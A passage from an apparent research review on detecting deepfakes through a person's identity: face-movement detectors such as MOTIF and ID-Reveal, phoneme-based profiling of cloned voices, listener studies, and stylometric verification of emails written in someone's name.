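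However, the researchers had enrolled both people in each of those swaps. The rule sets no minimum for the behavioural match, so if only Cruise were enrolled, he would always be the closest match, even if the match was poor. When the driver is a stranger, the system can reject the fake only if another enrolled person behaves more like the driver than Cruise does. The rule therefore needs many other enrolled people to work well.

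Agarwal and colleagues also varied the number of reference clips for each politician. With two clips, the system classified 65.4 per cent of test clips correctly. Accuracy rose to 92.2 per cent with 30 clips, 94.0 with 100, 97.3 with 1,000 and 97.7 with 2,000. Thirty clips amount to at most two minutes of footage, far less than the 12.5 hours used for the Obama model.

But the researchers drew those clips at random from hours of video, so even two minutes could cover many occasions. The tests of POI-Forensics suggest that this variety matters a lot. With a single reference video, its AUC never exceeded 84 per cent, however long the video was. With at least 40 segments (about two minutes) from several videos, it reached 92 per cent. So a few clips can be enough, as long as they come from different recordings.

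Agarwal and colleagues compared recordings of 28 actors talking in situations that ranged from a chat on a couch to a speech at a podium. Behavior-Net's embeddings were most alike for the same actor in the same situation, less alike for the same actor in different situations, and less alike still for different actors in the same situation. A shared encoder therefore has the same difficulty with new settings as the Obama model.

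A later retest may show how much this reduces performance. Agarwal and colleagues reported an AUC of 93 per cent on face-swaps of these actors. *ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) tested the same method on face-swaps from the same collection and got 77 per cent. It excluded every reference video filmed in the same situation as the questioned one, whereas the original test divided the videos at random. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the setting may not explain the whole drop.

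### Early attempts to separate behaviour from appearance

Agarwal and colleagues had some evidence that Behavior-Net did more than recognise faces. A face-swap's behavioural embedding was much closer to the driver, who supplied the movements, than to the person whose face it showed, as it should be if the model measures behaviour. But a face-swap usually replaces only the central part of the face and keeps the rest of the driver's head, so some of the similarity could come from head shape.

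ID-Reveal tackled the problem during training. It describes each frame with 62 numbers, of which 40 represent face shape, 10 expression and 12 head position. While the encoder learns to tell people apart, a second network is trained to fool it by combining one person's face shape with another person's expressions. The second network works on one frame at a time and can correct the look of the face but not the timing of its movements, so the encoder should learn to rely on timing. On the collection with the 28 actors, ID-Reveal reached an AUC of 96 per cent for face-swaps and 87 per cent for reenactments.

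*Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) reduced the reference set to a single three-second clip with sound. Its training data included fakes as well as genuine video, so it is partly a general detector. Its AUC was 99.4 per cent on 200 videos from KoDF, a Korean collection, but 79.8 per cent on FaceForensics++.

The reference clip seems to contribute little to the high scores. When Boo and colleagues removed the part of Referee that brings in the reference person's identity, the AUC on FakeAVCeleb, the collection they had used for training, fell only from 99.71 to 99.33 per cent. Cutting the clip from three seconds to one did not change the AUC. Referee can apparently detect nearly all the fakes in FakeAVCeleb without the person's identity, which leaves little room for a reference to help. The reference may matter more for unfamiliar fakes, but they ran this comparison only on FakeAVCeleb.

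### What MOTIF found

These systems were each tested as a whole, which cannot show whether they relied on the face or the movement. *MOTIF* is the most direct test so far. It keeps the encoder, training videos and enrolment procedure the same and changes only the information the encoder receives.

They started with a 3D morphable model, a statistical model built from 3D scans of human faces. It represents any face as a mixture of standard patterns, and the amount of each pattern is called a coefficient. Software fits the model to a video and returns 150 coefficients for each frame. Of these, 80 describe the shape of the face, which should stay constant for a given person, and 64 describe the expression. Three give the angle of the head, and three give its position relative to the camera.

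The researchers trained one encoder on the shape coefficients, one on all the other coefficients and one on the full set. They trained two versions of each. One received the coefficients frame by frame, so it could follow changes over time. The other received only their average over the clip, which removes all movement. The next table gives the average AUC for each combination across three collections of fakes, from the paper's test of the coefficients. The researchers left out a fourth collection, DF-TIMIT, because every version scored 100 per cent on it.

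| Coefficients | Average over the clip | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Face shape | 89.4 | 90.4 |
| Expression, head angle and position | 88.8 | 89.7 |
| All | 89.0 | 90.6 |

Face shape tracked over time scored 90.4 per cent, against 90.6 per cent for the full description. Tracking the coefficients over time added 1.0 point for shape, 0.9 for expression and head position, and 1.6 for everything together. The average face shape, with no movement, scored only 1.2 points below the full description tracked over time.

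The score of 90.4 per cent for "shape" may include some behaviour. A person's face does not change shape while they talk, so the average across frames should be the best estimate of its shape. The changes from frame to frame should be only error, yet they improved the results. The researchers suspect that the shape coefficients absorb some of the expression, because the software fits each frame separately and the shape and expression coefficients both deform the same surface. An open mouth, for example, might come out partly as a longer jaw.

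This caveat applies less to the averaged coefficients, because the rhythm of someone's speech or the timing of their nods could not affect an average, though a habitual half-smile could. The version with averaged shape coefficients still scored 89.4 per cent.

It is also unclear whether the face-swap results measure behaviour. *MOTIF* describes a face-swap as a video that replaces the target's face but keeps the target's performance. If the researchers compared these fakes with reference videos of the same target, the difference in face shape should have been enough to detect them. In an impersonation, by contrast, the target's face appears with someone else's behaviour.

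Reenactments are more informative, because they keep the protected person's likeness but take the movement from someone else. The average face shape gave an AUC of 87.6 per cent on reenactments from DeepSpeak, a recent collection, and 85.7 per cent on those from KoDF, although one would expect it to be nearly useless there. The full description, read frame by frame, gave 90.5 and 86.8 per cent.

The most likely explanation is that the forgery software does not reproduce the face exactly, and the detector picks up the difference. Habitual expressions could also contribute by affecting the shape coefficients. Neither effect depends on how the person moves from one moment to the next. If so, the detector catches many reenactments because the copied face is slightly wrong, and this will work less well as the software improves.

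*MOTIF* also contains better evidence that the model is measuring behaviour. In a separate test, the researchers reconstructed the surface of the lips as 968 points and subtracted each point's average position in each three-second window. This removes the resting shape of the lips and leaves only their movement. An encoder given only this movement averaged an AUC of 84.7 per cent across all four collections, compared with 92.9 per cent for the encoder that used all the coefficients. Combining the two gave 93.1 per cent.

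Adding lip movement to the coefficients helped most where the coefficients alone did worst. It raised the AUC from 58.3 to 67.4 per cent on the lip-sync fakes in FakeAVCeleb, and from 86.8 to 90.4 per cent on the KoDF reenactments. Lip movement carries useful information about identity, but it adds little to the average because the coefficients already detect most of the same fakes.

### Comparison with general detectors

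MOTIF compared the combined system with four general detectors and with ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics. It ran every test at the original quality and again after the kind of heavy compression that social media platforms apply. The table shows average AUCs over all four collections.

| System | Original quality | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| LipForensics (general) | 95.2 | 70.4 |
| RealForensics (general) | 91.4 | 69.6 |
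| FTCN (general) | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| Seferbekov (general) | 85.0 | 61.7 |
| MOTIF | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| ID-Reveal | 80.1 | 77.0 |
| POI-Forensics, picture only | 75.7 | 74.6 |

MOTIF scores 90.8 per cent here, but the paper gives 93.1 per cent for the same combination in its test of the lips. The paper does not explain the difference, most of which comes from FakeAVCeleb. The table above is the right one for comparing MOTIF with other systems.

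At the original quality, the best general detector was LipForensics, which looks for irregular mouth movements and scored 4.4 points higher than MOTIF. After compression, MOTIF was ahead. It lost 4.6 points, while the general detectors lost 24.6 on average because compression destroys many of the fine traces they rely on. MOTIF's smaller loss is the strongest practical argument for using a reference set.

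Compression lowered MOTIF's AUC only slightly on average, but the drop was larger on the newer fakes in DeepSpeak, from 88.0 to 76.5 per cent for reenactments and from 87.3 to 71.5 for lip-sync fakes. Its scores of 100 per cent at both qualities on DF-TIMIT raised the average. RealForensics did better on DeepSpeak's compressed lip-sync fakes, with 83.5 per cent.

In this comparison, MOTIF's results varied most on lip-sync fakes. Its AUC was 97.2 per cent on KoDF but only 63.7 on FakeAVCeleb, even though the same program, Wav2Lip, made the lip-sync fakes in both, so the forgery method alone cannot explain the weakness. One possible cause is picture size, since FakeAVCeleb's videos are 224 pixels square and KoDF's are in full high definition. LipForensics could detect the FakeAVCeleb lip-sync fakes at their original quality, scoring 95.7 per cent. After compression its score fell to 59.1 per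 cent, and none of the seven systems detected the fakes reliably, with MOTIF scoring highest at 60.5.

### Why the older systems scored so much lower

Cozzolino and colleagues had reported an average AUC of 94.6 per cent for POI-Forensics at high quality, almost 19 points above the 75.7 it scored in the MOTIF comparison. Most of the gap probably arises because the MOTIF researchers switched off the sound, as their own system uses only the picture. Cozzolino and colleagues had also tested POI-Forensics on the picture alone. Its AUCs on their three groups of fakes with an altered picture were about 78, 73 and 71 per cent, and the average of 74 is close to the MOTIF result.

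That explanation does not apply to ID-Reveal, which never used sound. Its AUC on KoDF was 87.6 per cent in the POI-Forensics tests, 83.0 in the MOTIF comparison and 62.4 in tests by Boo and colleagues. Each team selected its own videos from the collection, and Boo and colleagues used only fakes in which software had generated the facial movement from a soundtrack. A difference of 25 points for one system on one collection shows how much the score depends on the choice of fakes, and makes small differences between systems in separate papers close to meaningless.

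### Detectors that use only appearance

If movement adds so little, a detector should work without it. Some of the MOTIF researchers had already built such a detector. *CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) fits a 3D face to a single frame and flattens its surface into a picture, like a map of the globe, so that the nose, eyes and mouth are in the same places whatever the pose. During training, the encoder sees half of this picture and learns to fill in the rest, while also learning to group pictures of the same person.

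CUPID takes ten frames from the questioned video and ten from each of ten reference videos, then scores the questioned video by the best match between any of its frames and any reference frame. The order of the frames has no effect, so the system cannot measure movement. Its average AUC was 89.3 per cent at the original quality and 86.1 after compression, compared with 90.8 and 86.2 for MOTIF. These averages are not strictly comparable, because Affatato and colleagues left out lip-sync fakes. They describe CUPID as "mostly identity-centric" and plan to add movement to deal with lip-sync fakes.

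The two systems differ most on KoDF, whose subjects are Korean, with CUPID reaching 78.9 per cent and MOTIF 94.8 per cent. Affatato and colleagues suspect that VoxCeleb2 contains too few Korean faces. But MOTIF also learned from VoxCeleb2, so the imbalance may harm a model of skin and colouring more than a model of face shape and movement.

In *Guard Me If You Know Me*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025) present VIPGuard, which works on single images. They adapted a language model that can also read images, teaching it first to describe facial features and then to decide whether two pictures show the same person. To enrol someone, they train a small set of numbers to represent that person's face, using 20 to 30 real photographs of them along with fakes and pictures of other people. The model can then explain its verdict by pointing to details such as the size of the eyes or a missing mole.

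On images of 22 people, VIPGuard's AUC was between 96.4 and 99.7 per cent for seven face-swap programs. It was above 97 per cent for six of the seven programs that generate a whole face, but 89.0 per cent for the seventh, GPT-4o. With only one real photograph of each person and no individual training, it scored between 71.0 and 89.7 per cent on older collections. Lin and colleagues accurately call the task "fine-grained face recognition", since their system could not detect a fake that got every detail of the face right and only the behaviour wrong.

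### How far "behavioural" is the right word

The fairest test of a behavioural model would use the same face every time and change only the driver, the person controlling it. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to this. The aim was to identify who is controlling an avatar, a synthetic likeness that its owner may use legitimately. For each of 35 people who had not appeared in training, the test compared videos in which the person drove their own likeness with videos in which somebody else drove it. All the videos in each comparison were synthetic and showed the same face, so neither the face nor the presence of synthesis could reveal who was driving.

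Their encoder removes appearance by subtraction. Suppose that the features of frame t consist of a fixed part a, which is the look of the face, and a changing part m(t), which is the movement. The difference between two neighbouring frames is then:

(a + m(t+1)) − (a + m(t)) = m(t+1) − m(t)

With the look of the face cancelled out, the system reached an AUC of 87.7 per cent on clips of about 2.6 seconds. Adding the raw appearance back made it perform worse. This is good evidence that facial movement can identify a driver, but it is not conclusive because the driving videos came from three collections filmed under different conditions. Chapariniya and colleagues cite work in which such models learned to recognise the source collection instead of the driver.

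An earlier study, *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features* (Chapariniya, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2025), used real conversations from video calls by 1,429 people. It fitted a 3D face to each frame and discarded the shape coefficients, so the encoder had to name the speaker from expression and jaw movement alone. The encoder was right about 95 per cent of the time when the training and test clips came from the same call, and about 50 per cent of the time when they came from different calls.

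Fifty per cent is far better than guessing, which would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. But the drop from 95 per cent shows that nearly half of the apparent success depended on something specific to the call, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the speaker's mood. The encoder had also trained on these speakers, with an average of about 60 clips each, so the result does not show how well it would recognise someone new.

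Discarding the shape coefficients also does not guarantee that all information about face shape is removed. Chapariniya and colleagues found that people whose estimated face shape drifted more between calls were harder to recognise, and they conclude that unstable estimates spoil the measurement of movement. The same result would appear if the expression coefficients contained some face shape and the encoder used it, because the leaked shape would be a reliable clue only for people whose estimates stayed stable. In *MOTIF*, expression may leak into shape instead. Both problems come from fitting each frame separately. *MOTIF* suggests fitting one consistent face to the whole clip, which should separate shape from expression more cleanly.

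Facial movement therefore differs between people, and an encoder can learn to use it, but a particular detector may not. "Behavioural" fairly describes the Obama model's correlations, the lip measurements in MOTIF and the avatar test. It is only partly right for Behavior-Net and ID-Reveal, which were designed to isolate behaviour but may also rely on appearance. It is mostly wrong for the full MOTIF system, since a motionless average of the face gives nearly the same accuracy. It does not apply to CUPID or VIPGuard. "Identity-based" is the safer term for the whole group.

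Someone who buys a detector described as a behavioural model may assume that it will keep working once fakes look perfect, because the person driving the fake will still have the wrong habits. But if the detector mainly compares faces, a forger could defeat it by copying the face more accurately, without imitating any mannerisms.

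## Can a person's way of speaking expose a cloned voice?

Throat length and vocal fold size limit the pitch and resonance a speaker can produce. Within those limits, each person develops habits of pronunciation, rhythm and pausing. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on identifying speakers, uses the phonetician Francis Nolan's distinction between the constraints of the vocal tract and the choices a speaker makes.

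A cloned voice may sound like the person it imitates but have different speaking habits, whether the clone reads out a script (text-to-speech) or alters someone else's live speech (voice conversion). But the sound of a voice and the speaker's habits are hard to separate in a recording. For example, a vowel's resonance depends on both the size of the speaker's mouth and where they have learned to put their tongue.

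### Why a good clone can pass speaker verification

Speaker verification checks whether a recording supports a claimed identity, as when a bank checks a caller's voice. Current systems use a speaker embedding, which represents a voice much as the face embeddings described earlier represent a face. The software first measures how the sound's energy spreads across frequencies in many short frames. A network such as ECAPA-TDNN then combines the frames into a single list of numbers, the embedding, giving some moments more weight than others. The system accepts the recording if this embedding is similar enough to the enrolled one, often using cosine similarity as the measure.

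Speaker verification works extremely well on genuine recordings. On VoxCeleb1-O, a standard test using celebrity speech, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 0.87 per cent and a later system 0.39 per cent, according to Yang and colleagues. But every impostor in that test is another real person, and the network isn't trained to distinguish a person's voice from a good copy of it.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a speaker verifier against cloned voices. They trained three free cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then generated another 20 minutes per person with each system. They set the verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, to accept only one in 10,000 attempts by other people.

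| Cloning system | Method | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two genuine recordings of one person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, so many clones fell within the normal range. Raising the threshold enough to stop them would also reject many real customers. Hong and colleagues trained the verifier themselves, so a bank's system might do better or worse, although they present the result as a weakness of commercial systems. They don't report how many genuine recordings passed at their threshold.

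One remedy is to add a general detector for synthetic speech. *SASV 2022* (Jung, Tak and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which an ordinary verifier had an equal error rate of 23.83 per cent once the test included fakes, and the best combined system reduced it to 0.13 per cent. That success has not carried over to new cloning software. The detector in Hong and colleagues' study had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on the three systems it had trained on and 24.84 per cent on eight others, although the second test had only 326 clips. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar decline in performance for a combined system. On an overall measure of error, where lower is better, it scored 0.04 on the collection it had trained on, but 0.32 and 0.40 on two others.

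### Building a profile from phonemes

A person-specific alternative is to examine the voice one phoneme at a time. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish words, such as the "p" and "b" in "pat" and "bat". A clone may match a person's overall voice but still pronounce particular sounds differently.

Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, built a simple model of one person's speech. Their software divides 100 genuine recordings of the person into phonemes, represents each occurrence as 768 numbers and groups these by phoneme. It then compares each phoneme in a questioned recording with every stored example of the same phoneme, keeps the smallest cosine distance, and averages these distances over the recording.

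*Profiling the Voice* (2026), from researchers at Wuhan University, replaces the stored examples with a statistical model. The method, Phoneme-based Voice Profiling, begins with alignment, in which one network marks where each phoneme starts and ends. A second network turns every short frame of sound into a list of numbers, z. Averaging the frames of one phoneme gives a single description of how the person pronounced it on that occasion:

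v = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

Nobody pronounces a phoneme the same way every time. The "a" in "man" is more nasal than the "a" in "cat", because the speaker is already preparing for the "n". The researchers therefore fit a Gaussian mixture model to each phoneme, using only genuine speech. This describes the person's pronunciations as several overlapping clouds of points:

P(v) = Σ πₖ N(v; μₖ, Σₖ), for k = 1 to 5

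Each of the five clouds has a centre μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a share πₖ of the examples. P(v) is high when a new pronunciation is close to the person's usual ones.

Next, the method weights each phoneme by how consistently the person pronounces it. The weight is w = exp(L̄/c), where L̄ is the average logarithm of P(v) over the person's reference examples and c is a constant. Tightly clustered pronunciations give a high L̄. The method keeps the 12 phonemes with the highest weights. If a short clip contains none of them, the method uses any other phonemes it has on file, or failing that, broad classes such as vowels.

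To score a clip, the software takes the logarithm L of P(v) for each phoneme and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L + 2000)/200))

It averages these scores by weight and combines the result with a whole-voice score, which comes from an ECAPA-TDNN embedding and its own mixture model:

final score = 0.8 × phoneme score + 0.2 × whole-voice score

In an invented example, a cloned clip contains two of the 12 phonemes. The first has an L of −1,900, a score of 0.62 and a weight of 3. The second has an L of −2,300, a score of 0.18 and a weight of 1. The weighted average of the two scores is 0.51. Even with a nearly perfect whole-voice score of 0.95, the clone's final score is only 0.60. A genuine clip with the same whole-voice score and a phoneme score of 0.80 would get 0.83.

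The weighting has two weaknesses. It favours sounds that a person always pronounces the same way, but everybody else may pronounce them that way too, which would make them little help in identifying the speaker. It also measures consistency on the same examples used to fit the model. A mixture of five clouds can fit a handful of examples almost perfectly, so a rare phoneme may look more consistent than it is. This could easily happen here because the researchers used only 1 per cent of each person's genuine speech as reference material. In their Chinese collection, that is about four minutes for the average speaker but only about three sentences for the speaker with the fewest recordings.

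### How accurate the profiles are

Salvi and colleagues compared their phoneme dictionary with a simpler profile that averages each recording into one list of numbers. Both used the same network, so the comparison isolates the effect of dividing speech into phonemes. The table gives equal error rates as percentages.

| Collection | Whole recordings | Phonemes |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 (13 synthesis systems) | 6.84 | 25.82 |
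| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians) | 30.88 | 27.48 |
| Purdue (5 cloning systems) | 26.49 | 17.55 |
| TIMIT-TTS (12 systems, one speaker) | 21.33 | 23.56 |

Phonemes helped on two collections and hurt on the other two, very badly on ASVspoof 2019. Salvi and colleagues note that clips in ASVspoof 2019 often contain less than a second of usable phonemes. The silences in that collection can also reveal which clips are fake, a known problem, and the phoneme method discards them. Neither profile is accurate enough to use alone. Even on the Purdue collection, the phoneme method misclassifies more than one clip in six at the equal error rate.

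Vowels and plosives (such as "p" and "t") were the most useful classes of sound, with average equal error rates of about 30 per cent each. Affricates, such as the "ch" in "church", were close to useless at 43 per cent. Vowels are common and affricates are rare, which explains part of the difference.

*Profiling the Voice* reports much better results, with an equal error rate of 11.37 per cent on a Chinese collection and 7.24 per cent on an English one. The Chinese collection covers ten public figures, with 34,014 genuine clips and 170,930 fakes from five recent cloning systems: F5-TTS, IndexTTS, LLaSA, OpenAudio-S1-mini and VoxCPM. The English collection, Famous Figures, also contains fakes from systems trained on the speaker being imitated.

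Nine general detectors did far worse on the same clips, with equal error rates from 39.5 to 68.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. That comparison makes the profile look better than it should, because detectors that do no better than guessing are easy to beat. A fairer comparison is with the network that supplies the profile's measurements. Other researchers had already tuned it to detect fake speech, and it can classify a clip without information about who is supposed to be speaking. The next table starts with that network alone and shows what the parts of the profile contribute.

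| System | Chinese figures, EER (%) | English figures, EER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, no profile | 21.13 | 13.97 |
| Profile without phonemes | 14.95 | 9.62 |
| Phonemes compared by cosine similarity, no mixture models | 14.49 | 7.20 |
| Phonemes without the whole-voice score | 13.44 | 7.43 |
| Full profile | 11.37 | 7.24 |

Almost two-thirds of the improvement over the network alone comes from comparing the clip with the person's genuine speech in any form. Dividing the speech into phonemes accounts for the rest, 3.6 points on the Chinese figures and 2.4 on the English ones. The mixture models outperform plain cosine similarity on the Chinese figures and match it on the English ones.

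### Habits or traces of synthesis?

The Wuhan researchers attribute their results to articulation habits that cloning systems fail to reproduce. The phoneme contribution is compatible with that, but a clone could also fail because it is synthetic, even if its pronunciation is perfect. A network tuned on fake speech produces different numbers for genuine and synthetic sound, whoever is speaking, so a model fitted to one person's genuine speech will give low scores to synthetic speech in general. None of the researchers' results can rule out this explanation, because all five networks they tried came from the same project on detecting fake speech.

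The paper shows that average phoneme measurements differ among ten English speakers, so the network keeps some information about identity. But each speaker's recordings may also share microphones and rooms, which would produce differences too. A more direct test, which the paper does not report, would give the profile genuine recordings of other people, preferably good impersonators. If the profile rejected them, it would be responding to the person rather than mostly detecting synthesis.

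Salvi and colleagues used a general-purpose speech network not tuned on fakes, so their results are better evidence of what a person's pronunciation can reveal. Their equal error rates of 18 to 27 per cent are well above those in *Profiling the Voice*. The gap suggests that the lower rates in that paper depend heavily on tuning, but it does not measure the effect of tuning because the collections differ.

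The forgers in the Chinese test also had little speech to work with. Each clone was based on one genuine clip, typically about seven seconds long, which may not contain every phoneme. Real forgers can find hours of a public figure's speech. The error rate was lower in the English collection, which includes clones made with more material. This is somewhat reassuring, but the speakers, language and cloning systems also differed.

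Neither method measures rhythm or pausing. Averaging the frames of a phoneme removes its duration, scoring phonemes separately removes their order, and Salvi and colleagues discard silences. They leave accent, intonation and rhythm to future work. Voice conversion is most likely to carry over these habits from the impersonator's own speech, so the two studies have not tested the most promising evidence against a live impersonator. What the studies call articulation mixes habit and anatomy, and a cloning system that gets better at copying the sound will probably get better at copying both.

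### When the real speaker sounds different

A profile also has to recognise the protected person when their speech changes. Stress tends to raise the pitch and loudness of speech, lack of sleep changes its timing, and a respiratory infection alters voice quality. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which speaker verification made more errors when comparing a recording of someone reading with one of them in conversation or talking to a pet. Shouting and whispering also caused serious problems. Some people remained hard to recognise through four generations of software, so a system with a low average error rate may still work poorly for a particular customer.

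A person's speaking habits may be no more stable than their vocal anatomy. In Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, her vowels moved towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s. A profile of her speech from early in her reign might not have matched her twenty years later, even if age had not physically changed her voice. Moving to a new region or learning another language can also change how people pronounce their first language.

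The Wuhan researchers may have removed many of these difficult cases from their Chinese collection. To make sure that each clip contained the right speaker, they ran speaker verification on the genuine recordings and discarded clips that differed too much from the person's usual voice. This removes interviewers and background voices, but it could also remove clips of the protected person speaking with a cold or shouting at a rally, which the profile would be most likely to reject by mistake. The reported error rates may therefore be lower than those in everyday use.

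Salvi and colleagues tested poor recordings by adding noise to the questioned clips while keeping the reference material clean. At the highest noise level, the average equal error rate rose by 3.6 points for phonemes and by 9.0 points for whole recordings. Mu-law coding, which telephone networks use, raised the phoneme error rate by only 0.7 points. This is encouraging for phone calls, but many lines also cut off the high frequencies that distinguish sounds such as "s" and "f", and the test did not include that.

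A change of language is harder still to handle. A profile built from someone's German interviews contains no examples of Russian's soft consonants, so the Wuhan method would have to rely on the sounds the two languages share or on its broad classes of sounds. Salvi and colleagues tested only English, and the Wuhan researchers tested two languages but always built the profile from the same language as the clips they were checking. Cloning software can also make a cloned voice speak a language in which no genuine recordings of the person exist, leaving nothing suitable to compare it with.

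### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans. They asked 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person, without mentioning AI. Listeners said "same person" about 80 per cent of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, but rarely when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real clips and 61 per cent of the clones.

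In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, the largest listening study so far, Müller and Choong (2026) conclude that people now distrust real speech more. They collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on 138 speech systems. Listeners spotted 71.2 per cent of fakes, nearly the same as in a similar study in 2021, but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services. They recognised 64.1 per cent of genuine clips, down from 72.7 per cent in the earlier study. The two studies took their clips from different collections, however, so the recordings may explain some of the drop.

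Training helps listeners detect fake speech a little at most. In that study, players saw the correct answer each time, and their accuracy rose from 67 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after fifteen. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech without improving their judgements.

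Having a genuine recording to compare with helps more. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people on clips in English and Mandarin. Listeners who heard one clip at a time were right 70 per cent of the time, while those who heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence picked the fake 86 per cent of the time. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, but standard signal-detection theory predicts that this alone would raise accuracy to only about 78 per cent, so hearing the same words in the real voice probably helped as well. Few people who receive a suspicious call have such a recording.

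Listeners use some speaking habits that the phoneme profiles leave out. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the most successful listeners mentioned speech pace more often than the least successful, who relied more on breathing. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. The six recordings that every listener classified correctly were all real, five were unscripted, and they contained hesitations and mouth clicks. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. That advice is better suited to detecting a clone reading a script than live voice conversion, in which a person supplies the speech and can hesitate naturally.

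Evidence is mixed on whether people detect cloned voices better when they know the speaker, although they should have an advantage because they remember how that person talks. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played real and cloned interviews with Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners. The listeners correctly judged whether a recording was real 76.7 per cent of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9 per cent when they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. López-Jareño and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which accuracy was about 50 per cent for unfamiliar voices and 80 per cent for familiar ones, but clones were cruder then.

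In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers also rated the voices. People who knew the speaker rated the clones about the same as the recordings or lower for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Participants were not asked to identify fakes, so the results don't show whether a friend would have caught one. Rosi and colleagues suspect that cloning software smooths out accents and speaking styles, which makes a voice more pleasant to a stranger but less like the person a friend knows.

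## Can writing style show that an AI is writing in someone's name?

An analyst examining an email has only its text and a record of when the account sent it and to whom. Authorship verification compares the text with a reference set of the protected person's genuine writing and tests whether the same person is likely to have written both. In a related task, authorship attribution, the analyst picks the most likely author from a list of candidates. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) argues that checking one claimed author takes less computing than attribution, so it would be practical for a company to run a separate classifier for every sender.

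### Which habits the methods measure

Function words such as "the", "but" and "with" carry grammar more than meaning. Writers need them whatever the subject and choose them with little thought. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that researchers who study what a text is about usually remove these words, while those who use stylometry, the measurement of writing style, prioritise them.

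Many methods also count character sequences, which are short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation. Someone who often writes "let me know" will often repeat the nine characters "let me kn". Punctuation can also help identify a writer, even when a forger tries to copy it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists showed that he used them for a different grammatical purpose.

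Newer methods use style embeddings, which work like the face and voice embeddings described earlier but represent text. LUAR, a widely used network, was trained on Reddit posts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested it on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people and measured an AUC of 0.96.

An embedding may reflect what people write about as well as how they write. To check this, Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, shuffled the words of each text, which destroys the style but keeps the subject. LUAR's accuracy at identifying the author fell from 71 to 21 per cent, while a general-purpose embedding's fell only from 39 to 36 per cent. LUAR therefore depends heavily, though not exclusively, on style. Some other methods hide the subject by replacing nouns, verbs and adjectives with grammatical labels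 before comparing texts.

### Burrows's Delta on three words

John Burrows introduced a simple measure of stylistic distance in 2002, and researchers still use it. It normally compares the 50 to 500 most frequent words, according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). For a questioned text Q, known writing K and n words, the formula is:

Δ(Q, K) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(K)|, where zᵢ = (fᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

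Here fᵢ is how often the text uses word i, μᵢ is the average across a group of writers, and σᵢ is the standard deviation in that group. The z-score is the number of standard deviations fᵢ is above or below the average. Scaling by the standard deviation keeps very common words from dominating the result. In an invented example, an analyst compares an unusually long email of 1,000 words with an author's known writing. All frequencies are per 1,000 words.

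| Word | Average (μ) | Spread (σ) | Known author | Email | z, author | z, email | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 10 | 60 | 45 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| with | 7 | 2 | 6 | 7 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 4.0, so Delta is 4.0 / 3, or about 1.33. In attribution, the analyst would calculate Delta for every candidate and choose the candidate with the lowest score. Verification needs a threshold instead. If the author's genuine emails usually score between 0.5 and 0.9 against the reference set, 1.33 is suspicious.

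Half of the total comes from "but", which the email uses only four fewer times than expected. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) breaks several versions of Delta down by word in this way, so that an analyst can see what produced a result, which is harder to do with an embedding.

### Adding habits of timing and contact

Earlier models of account behaviour were a defence against criminals who had taken over genuine accounts. Checking the sender's address does not help against them, because the address is real.

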